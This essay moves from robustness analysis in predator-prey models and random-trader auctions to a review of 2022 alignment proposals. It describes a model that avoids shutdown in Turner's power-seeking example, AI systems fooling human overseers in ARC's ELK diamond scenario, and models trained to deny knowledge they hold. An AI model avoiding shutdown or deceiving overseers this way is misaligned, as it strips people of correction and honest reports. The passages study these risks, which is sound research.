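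Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova questioned the core in *Buyer Beware*, a 2011 article on robustness in biology and economics. Models that agree often share assumptions that are just as false as the ones that vary, so nobody can tell whether the agreement comes from the biology or from a shared false assumption. For example, Bohr's model of hydrogen, with circular orbits, and Sommerfeld's, with elliptical ones, both gave the right energy levels, but both wrongly assumed that the electron follows a definite orbit. The predator-prey models in the table make different assumptions about crowding and appetite, but all of them assume that the animals mix evenly, that individuals of the same species are identical, and that the predators have no other food. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova concluded that robustness analysis is a method for discovering hypotheses, not for confirming them.

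Weisberg and Reisman partly answer this objection. They tested the principle in simulations where individual animals live and die by chance in a space divided into separate locations, and found that it still held. So the principle does not depend on treating a population as one smooth quantity. But nobody can simulate every alternative, and the simulations have assumptions of their own. Räz's proof does not cover these simulations, because it applies to only one type of equation.

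Weisberg defends a conditional theorem: if the number of predators depends mostly on the growth of the prey, and the number of prey mostly on the deaths of the predators, then a general pesticide will favour the prey, provided nothing else interferes. He does not claim that agreement between models shows what will happen in a particular field or sea. An ecologist still has to find out whether the real system meets these conditions. On his account, robustness supports the link between the conditions and the result. He thinks biologists can have some confidence in that link without testing it directly, because they already have reason to believe that equations of this kind can represent populations adequately.

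How much this differs from the critics' view is debatable. The philosopher Harris counts Weisberg among those who think that robustness can help to confirm a model's conclusion, and Odenbaugh and Alexandrova among those who deny it. Both sides can accept that an ecologist should look at a sprayed field before predicting what will happen in the next one. Even then, the evidence may be hard to interpret. After growers in California began spraying their citrus groves with DDT in the 1940s, an insect called the cottony cushion scale multiplied because the spray killed the beetles that ate it. The increase seems to fit the Volterra principle, but it can be explained more simply by the fact that DDT harmed the beetles much more than the scale.

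### Traders who bid at random

The predator-prey models became more realistic at each step, but economists have also tested an assumption by replacing it with a less realistic one. In the usual theory of markets, traders try to make as much profit as they can. Friedman defended this assumption by pointing to its successful predictions. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder asked what would happen to those predictions if traders did not try to make a profit at all.

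Their article, *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, compares people with computer programs in a double auction, a market where buyers can call out bids and sellers can call out asking prices at any time, and two of them trade when a bid meets an asking price. Each market had six buyers and six sellers. Gode and Sunder told every buyer what each unit was worth to her and every seller what each unit cost him, and the difference between that figure and the price was the trader's profit. They set up five markets with different values and costs, and ran each with three kinds of trader:

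- Business students, who traded for profit in the ordinary way.
- Unconstrained programs, which named any price from 1 to 200 with equal probability.
- Constrained programs, which also named prices at random, but never bid more than a unit was worth to them or asked for less than it cost.

The programs had no memory or strategy. Gode and Sunder measured efficiency as the traders' total profit divided by the largest total the market allowed. Average efficiency over the five markets was about 98 per cent for the students, about 99 per cent for the constrained programs and about 78 per cent for the unconstrained ones. The unconstrained programs reached 49 per cent in their worst market.

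Most of the efficiency therefore came from the rules of the auction and the ban on trading at a loss. This is easier to understand with a single trade. If a unit is worth 120 to the buyer and costs the seller 80, they gain 40 between them at any price from 80 to 120. The price only decides how they share it. Traders who avoid losses make only trades that create some gain, and if they have enough time they will find most of the good ones. (Gary Becker had used a similar argument in 1962. He showed that people who choose at random among the things they can afford will still, on average, buy less of something when its price rises.)

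The unconstrained programs' prices jumped around without any pattern. The constrained programs' prices were more erratic than the students', but in each trading period they drifted towards the equilibrium, the price at which buyers want to buy exactly as many units as sellers want to sell. This happened without any learning, because buyers with high values and sellers with low costs tended to trade early, when more of their random prices were acceptable to someone, and the remaining traders' prices fell into a narrower range. It looked as if prices might approach equilibrium even without intelligent traders.

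Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed in 1997 that this depended mostly on which markets Gode and Sunder had chosen. In *Zero Is Not Enough*, they calculated the average price that constrained random traders should produce and checked it with simulations. The average is close to the equilibrium price when supply and demand are roughly symmetrical, meaning that sellers' costs rise from one unit to the next about as steeply as buyers' values fall. In other markets it can be far off.

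Suppose a market has six buyers who each want one unit and value it at 150, and three sellers who each have one unit that costs them 50. Half the buyers have to go without, so buyers who want a profit will outbid one another until the price is close to 150. Random buyers instead bid anything from 0 to 150, and random sellers ask for anything from 50 to 200. For simplicity, assume that one buyer and one seller meet at a time and trade at the midpoint whenever the bid is at least as high as the asking price. In successful trades, the asking prices then average 83 and the bids 117, so the average price is 100. All three sellers will eventually trade, and each trade produces a combined profit of 100, for a total of 300, the most this market allows. The random traders are therefore perfectly efficient, but their average price is a third below the equilibrium. They also share the profit equally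 between buyers and sellers, when in theory nearly all of it should go to the sellers.

Cliff and Bruten then used traders with a little more ability. Each trader had a profit margin, which it raised or lowered according to the latest bids, asking prices and trades. With this simple rule, prices approached the equilibrium in markets where they had failed to do so with random traders. These traders reacted to what others were doing, but they did not work out the best possible bid.

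The two studies show that two results economists often derive from the same assumption have different requirements. For a double auction of this type to be efficient, traders need to do little more than refuse to lose money. For it to reach the equilibrium price, which determines how buyers and sellers share the gains, traders generally need to adjust to one another. Neither result requires traders to maximise their profits, so observing either one in a real market is little evidence that traders there do so.

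Odenbaugh and Alexandrova's warning applies here too, because all these traders follow the same auction rules and have a fixed value or cost for every unit. People who buy shares to sell them later have no such fixed value, because a share's worth to them depends on what they expect someone else to pay for it. A rule against bidding more than a share is worth would therefore hardly restrain a buyer whose expectations were wildly high.

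## How the proposals called productive mistakes in 2022 have fared

Gode and Sunder could test an assumption by running a market without it. Alignment researchers can rarely do this, because many of their proposals are for AI systems that don't exist yet. In April 2022 Adam Shimi, writing for Conjecture, argued that researchers should pursue many flawed approaches anyway.

Shimi's reason was that each approach reveals evidence the others miss. Someone who keeps approaching a problem the same way learns less and less, so ten copies of the best researcher would discover less than ten people who think differently. His example was Einstein, who was a weaker mathematician than Henri Poincaré but better at seeing what the known laws of physics implied. Shimi also borrowed a habit from the investor Paul Graham, who looks at an unimpressive start-up and asks what it could grow into.

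The argument works only if the approaches would fail for different reasons. If they all rest on one doubtful assumption, adding more helps little, as with Shimi's stories about AI risk. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), sees this weakness in much current work. In the 2026 post announcing his return to ARC, he wrote that attempts to shape what AI systems learn from training are highly correlated. They could all fail if capable systems come to pursue whatever their training rewards, however developers set up that training.

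### Copernicus and Hilbert

Shimi says that Copernicus's system of 1543 at first predicted observations less well than Ptolemy's. Historians who have compared the tables mostly find them about equally inaccurate, but either way nobody could have preferred Copernicus for his accuracy. What his system offered was a common scale. Venus never appears more than about 46 degrees from the sun. If it circles the sun inside the earth's orbit, our line of sight at that moment just touches its orbit, so its distance from the sun, as a fraction of the earth's, is

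sin 46° ≈ 0.72

Astronomers using Ptolemy's system needed an extra assumption to compare the orbits of different planets. In 1619 Johannes Kepler used the planets' distances from the sun to show that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its distance. By modern figures, Venus's year is 0.615 times Earth's and its distance from the sun is 0.723 times Earth's, and 0.615² and 0.723³ both come to 0.378.

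Copernicus mistakenly built the orbits out of circles. Kepler noticed the mistake when a circular model of Mars's orbit disagreed with Tycho Brahe's observations by 8 minutes of arc, about a quarter of the moon's width, and in 1609 he replaced the circle with an ellipse. The circles had taught astronomers very little. Copernicus's system helped because part of it was true and because Kepler could change the shape of the orbits without moving the sun.

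The mistake contributed more to the result in Shimi's other example, the origin of computer science in a dispute over the foundations of mathematics. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that could decide whether any given statement follows from given axioms. Hilbert expected that one existed. Anyone who found one could have presented it without defining "procedure" in general, but to prove that there is none, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing first had to define what counts as a procedure. Turing's definition, published in 1936, was an imaginary machine that became a foundation of computer science. Hilbert's mistake was productive because his question was precise enough for someone to prove that the answer was no.

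### Objections to Shimi's argument

Computer science was not what Hilbert wanted, though. One of Shimi's readers similarly objected that alignment researchers have a particular problem to solve. They would have failed if they founded a new science but found no way to control powerful AI systems. Shimi's essay claims that the current proposals provide tools for this problem, but an advocate of Hilbert's programme could have said the same of that programme in 1928.

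Shimi's historical examples are also all successes. The Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons wrote that great minds probably make more errors than lesser ones, and that hardly a hundredth of their guesses may leave any record (reprinted on the website Farnam Street). Suppose scientists have 1,000 unpromising ideas, and 10 turn out to be valuable. If historians remember all 10 but only one in a hundred of the rest, the history books will contain about ten good ideas and ten bad ones, so an unpromising idea will seem to have an even chance of success when its real chance was 1 per cent. This does not refute Shimi, who expected most new ideas to be garbage, but it makes his examples much less encouraging than they seem.

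The reader who asked whether great ideas had any recognisable qualities at the time also worried about pursuing variety for its own sake. He thought the best kind of variety appears when many people think about the problem in a principled way, and that pushing for more could produce wacky approaches from people who had stopped thinking carefully too early. Aiming for a complete solution or for long shots seemed wrong to him, but he did not know what researchers should aim for instead.

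Another reader pointed out that the alignment problem may have no solution. Mathematicians looked for a general formula for equations of the fifth degree until Paolo Ruffini and Niels Henrik Abel showed that none exists using only ordinary arithmetic and roots. Computer scientists have a similar theorem about databases that keep copies in several places. If the connection between two copies of a bank's records fails, the bank must either refuse some withdrawals or risk paying out the same money twice. The reader wanted at least a few people to try to prove that alignment is impossible. Shimi was open to this and sent him a classic paper on impossibility proofs.

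Such a proof would not necessarily end the work. Engineers still build databases by choosing which guarantee to give up, and computers can approximate the roots of a fifth-degree equation to any number of decimal places. An impossibility proof shows researchers which version of the goal to abandon. As Hilbert's case suggests, they may also need to attempt the impossible version first to learn exactly what they are asking for.

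### Telling an insight from a foothold

In *Intuitions about solving hard problems* (2022), published about two weeks after Shimi's essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a way to judge ideas before anyone knows how they turn out. He suggested that people who have made a breakthrough should be able to explain its key insight compellingly. Listeners need not believe the idea, but they should readily see that it would be important if true. Einstein's idea that gravity is equivalent to acceleration passes this test. Ngo admitted that Turing's machine might not have, because a reasonable person could have taken it for a complicated mess before Turing used it to prove anything.

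Ngo thought that no existing alignment proposal contained an insight strong enough for the hardest version of the problem. In most of machine learning, people can try things somewhat at random and measure whether they help. He argued that this is dangerous in alignment, because someone who keeps revising a proposal may only make its flaw harder to see. In Wimsatt's terms, the researcher can no longer find the faulty assumption. Ngo therefore asked people to say which part of a proposal was supposed to solve the hard part of the problem.

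Shimi replied that this test would have ruled out many productive mistakes early. He accused Ngo of a double standard, since Ngo had considered Darwin's and Einstein's ideas in their finished form but Turing's idea before it had produced results. Shimi argued that an insight often seems compelling only to people who have grown up with the theory it led to. Ngo answered that Darwin's insight had come decades before his mature theory. But he liked the idea of productive mistakes, and suggested that part of the trouble was communication. Some researchers, he said, believe they have an insight that could solve the problem, while others have made very little progress and are working on the best thing they can think of. Ngo said he would be fairly happy if his essay only led people in the second group to admit that they were in it, and Shimi agreed.

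This distinction is useful because it doesn't require anyone to predict which ideas will succeed. A researcher with only a foothold can carry on, and newcomers waste less time looking for an insight that isn't there. Two others disagreed with Ngo's approach more deeply, from opposite sides. Eric Drexler, an engineer, replied that alignment is an engineering task, and that people reached space by improving and combining many components, not through one special insight. In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, Wentworth (2022) complained that the most common failing among would-be alignment researchers is to look for clever ways to avoid the hard parts, for example by leaving them to a future AI system.

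### The seven proposals

Shimi's list gives some idea of what he counted as productive. He had a doubt and a hope about each proposal:

| Proposal | Shimi's doubt in 2022 | What he valued |
|---|---|---|
| Eliciting latent knowledge (ARC) | How ARC stated the problem, and every solution so far | The discussion it had started |
| Brain-like AI (Steven Byrnes) | Other kinds of powerful AI may come first | A reliable way to apply neuroscience to alignment |
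| Natural abstractions (John Wentworth) | The central hypothesis may be false | A new way to think about why human values are hard to specify |
| Training stories (Evan Hubinger) | They may be the wrong basis for guarantees | A common language for describing failures |
| Power-seeking theorems (Alex Turner) | Real goals may not be distributed as the theorems assume | A clearer picture of instrumental convergence |
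| Infra-Bayesianism (Vanessa Kosoy) | It may not help to capture human values | Mathematics for agents that cannot model their whole world |
| Multi-agent processes (Andrew Critch) | Competition may be too weak to cause the problem | Attention to the structure of society |

### Eliciting latent knowledge

ARC published its report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) in December 2021. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and is excellent at predicting what the cameras will show. If a thief puts a photograph of the diamond in front of a camera, the system may know this, but its owners see only a diamond on the screen. They can train the system to answer questions by rewarding the answers they believe are right. An honest system will earn these rewards, but so will one that says whatever a person watching the screen would think. Their answers differ only when the screen has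 fooled people, who will then reward the wrong answer.

When ARC released the report, it described the main difficulty as learning to translate between an AI system's model of the world and a human's. Its researchers used an approach they call builder-breaker, in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker looks for any plausible way it could fail. For example, a builder might favour simple systems, in the hope that honesty is simpler than predicting human mistakes. A breaker could then imagine a system whose concepts are so foreign that translating them takes more work than predicting people. ARC admits that researchers who work this way may miss methods that would succeed on realistic systems, but they can reject most ideas without building anything.

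Early in 2022 ARC offered prizes for new solutions. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 of them $5,000 to $20,000 each, which supports Shimi's remark about the discussion. But its researchers soon changed direction, and ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from late 2022, describes the approach they came to consider the most promising. They would first explain why the system predicts a picture of a diamond in ordinary cases, when the diamond is really there. If that explanation did not account for a new prediction, the method would flag the prediction, even if nobody had anticipated the trick involved. By October 2024 ARC was no longer pursuing most of the approaches in the ELK report.

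The new approach needs a mathematical definition of an explanation, less strict than a proof but still something a computer can search for. Such explanations might also help estimate the chance of a very rare failure. For example, suppose a network behaves badly only when a scrambling function produces one particular string of 40 bits. Seeing this happen would take about 2⁴⁰, or a trillion, random trials on average. But someone who understood the network could treat the function's output as random and estimate the chance at 2⁻⁴⁰ without any trials. When ARC's researchers tried a method of this type on small language models, it did better than random sampling but not better than searching for inputs that cause the rare output.

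A critic of the 2024 overview thought ARC had built too much on one idea. He compared this to Stephen Wolfram's hope of deriving all of physics from cellular automata, grids of cells that follow simple rules. An ARC researcher said this was probably the best critique of the agenda he had read. He still defended the search for mathematical explanations, but conceded that ARC had spent too long on a narrow version of it. He also said that every alignment method AI companies were not already using, including ARC's, was largely unproven. In May 2025 David Matolcsi, who had worked at ARC, wrote about the obstacles to anomaly detection, and ARC introduced his posts on its blog.

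Later in 2025 the goal changed again. ARC's *Competing with sampling* reports that ARC's researchers have made faster progress since they began trying to beat random sampling at understanding what a neural network outputs. This goal is more concrete than a general theory of explanation, and researchers can measure whether a method achieves it. A later update from ARC says that much of what its researchers now consider central is missing from both the 2024 overview and Matolcsi's posts.

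Christiano gave ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make human researchers obsolete. He thinks it very likely that everything a computer does has a good explanation, but that finding one is more likely than not to be much harder than training the network. He wrote that if ARC fails, there is a significant chance it will know within 6 to 12 months. Nobody could have said this about the 2021 proposals, which no experiment could confirm, although breakers could refute them.

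ELK therefore has a fairly good claim to being a productive mistake. ARC kept the question and much of the method, gave up most of the answers, and arrived at something it can test. Ngo's essay describes part of how this happened. He had asked Christiano which part of ELK was meant to solve the problem of translating between concepts. Christiano mainly answered that it might be easy, but also mentioned something about the structure of explanations, which Ngo did not understand well enough to discuss. That idea was a foothold that became ARC's main line of work, though it is still unknown whether it was also an insight.

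Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) studied a similar question experimentally in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained language models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. An AI auditor then had to discover the secret using various techniques. The best ones involved writing the beginning of the model's answer and letting it continue, which often led it to reveal what it knew. The researchers could score these techniques because they had planted the secrets themselves. In ARC's harder case, nobody knows the right answer, so success in these experiments does not show that a technique would work there.

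### Power-seeking theorems

Alex Turner wanted to prove that agents with very different goals tend to seek power. For example, suppose an agent can either let people switch it off, which leaves it in one final state, or stay on and choose among three other final states. Four different rewards can be assigned to these states in 24 ways. In 18 of them, the best state is one of the three the agent can reach only by staying on, so an optimal agent avoids being switched off for three quarters of these goals.

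Shimi doubted that shuffling rewards resembles the way real systems get their goals. In the example, a developer does not draw one of the 24 orders at random, and could deliberately choose one of the 6 in which being switched off is best. We can learn about trained systems from a count of goals only if someone also shows that training picks goals roughly as a random draw would. Turner's theorems also assumed a perfectly optimal agent. He and Prasad Tadepalli then relaxed this assumption and found similar tendencies in many other ways of making decisions, though the result still depended on counting possible goals.

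Turner himself soon became more critical than Shimi. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, Turner (2022) wrote that he should have stopped working on power-seeking much earlier. When a reader asked why, he replied that it seemed unlikely that people would never have solved alignment without his theorems. He was still proud of having turned a vague idea into something provable, but he believed he had chosen the topic partly for comfort, because it had clear boundaries and proving theorems felt good whether or not they mattered for alignment. He was harsher about his related work on limiting an agent's side effects, which he called pointless for aligning very capable AI.

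The reader disagreed about power-seeking. She could imagine researchers using the theorems to design systems without such incentives, and she had often recommended the paper to colleagues at DeepMind because they took a formal paper more seriously than an informal argument. Persuading colleagues this way is a real use of the paper, but a slightly uncomfortable one. If the theorems' assumptions don't fit trained systems, people may accept a true conclusion because of a proof that doesn't support it, much as policymakers accept the conclusions of Pfleiderer's chameleon models.

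Turner also described a danger in Shimi's generous way of reading proposals. After Turner found an approach he believed in, he suddenly felt pessimistic about several older ones, including ELK, although he had no new objections to them. He suspected he had earlier told himself they could work because he did not want to admit how confused he was. Asking what an idea could grow into helps people notice its potential, but it can also help them put off giving it up.

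### Natural abstractions, infra-Bayesianism and Critch's processes

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that different minds studying the same world will learn many of the same concepts. If so, ARC's translation problem would be easier. In 2025 he and David Lorell proved a limited version, which applies to concepts with two properties. The bias of a loaded die, for example, explains everything the rolls have in common, and anyone can estimate it from just half of them. When one agent has a concept like this, any other agent that makes the same predictions, and whose own concepts also explain what the observations share, must have the information needed to reconstruct it. Wentworth and Lorell did not show that the concepts people care about, such as honesty or harm, have these properties, so Shimi's doubt about the hypothesis remains.

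Infra-Bayesianism deals with agents like the one in the earlier example, which considers only two kinds of biased coin when the coin is fair. Kosoy's agents can hold a hypothesis that leaves some things open, such as "the chance of heads is between 25 and 75 per cent", and they choose the action with the best worst case. Such an agent would decline a bet that costs 0.40 and pays 1 on heads, because in the worst case it expects to lose 0.15. In 2024 Kosoy proved worst-case guarantees for a simple problem, the repeated choice among options with uncertain payoffs. This is progress on what Shimi hoped the theory would achieve, but the guarantees do not address human values, an omission in the theory that had also worried him.

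Critch's account of competing companies and machines influenced Shimi most directly. Three months after doubting that competition was strong enough to cause a catastrophe, he used Critch's scenario to build his own model of uninterruptible optimisation. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues made a similar argument, that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems replace them, without any one system seizing power.

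The other two proposals are harder to judge. Byrnes has continued to study brain-like AI, but the most capable systems of 2026 are large neural networks trained first mainly on text and then on tasks, as Shimi expected. In Hubinger's training stories, developers explain what kind of system they want and why their training should produce it. AI developers and governments now discuss safety cases, which serve a similar purpose, but engineers in other industries had used these long before.

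### What an advocate's list can show

Shimi chose these seven proposals to illustrate his argument, and he did not list any that he considered unproductive. His standard was also easy to meet, because almost any serious proposal will start a discussion or clarify a misunderstanding. The success of all seven is therefore little evidence that flawed proposals are generally worth pursuing. For a fairer test, researchers could take every alignment proposal published in a single year, have people rate them at the time, and later check whether the ones rated productive had contributed more than the rest.

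Much of the later evidence also comes from the researchers themselves. Turner's criticism of his own work is more credible because he had more to gain from praising it. ARC's account of faster progress deserves more caution, although its researchers have been frank about what they abandoned.

The best case on the list may not support Shimi's point about variety. ARC's researchers learned from their mistakes by working on one problem for almost five years and revising their approach several times. Their work shows that a flawed proposal can be productive. But a field of a few persistent groups might learn as much this way as one with many different approaches, and nobody has compared the two.

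### The Refine incubator

In 2022 Shimi tried to produce more variety in alignment research by running Refine, an incubator at Conjecture that paid people for three months to develop their own ideas. His target, set in advance, was researchers with radically different agendas, not new followers of existing ones. Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, published that November, reports that two of the five participants were pursuing their own ideas, but that these were not radically different from established ones. One was still working out an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one felt unready to work on alignment directly. Shimi scored this as 0 out of 5 against his target.

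Shimi blamed the design of the programme. He had advertised mostly among effective altruists and rationalists, so he was unlikely to attract a linguist or a sociologist. Most participants did well on the traits that independent research requires, such as tolerating its hardships and coming up with ideas, but each needed to improve in at least one. Shimi also thought he should have given them a quick tour of existing work and more practice in finding holes in models of alignment. The participants still published about 25 posts between them, and all said they would highly recommend the programme.

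Five people are too few to show much. If each had a 10 per cent chance of founding a radically new agenda, the chance that none would do so is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. Refine's result is evidence only against a much higher rate, such as 50 per cent, at which all five would fail about 3 per cent of the time. Three months is also a short time to find a new approach to a hard problem, and most programmes may produce only variations on existing approaches at best.

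Shimi drew a stronger conclusion than follows from these numbers, because he had come to doubt the goal of training people to invent new approaches. He wrote that such training leaves the next generation to work out what would solve the problem. That might make sense for someone with plenty of time or no plan of their own, but he had a plan and thought time was short. Conjecture had no plans for another cohort. Shimi went back to studying why alignment is hard, and passed on what he had learned about productive mistakes to the organisers of another training programme.
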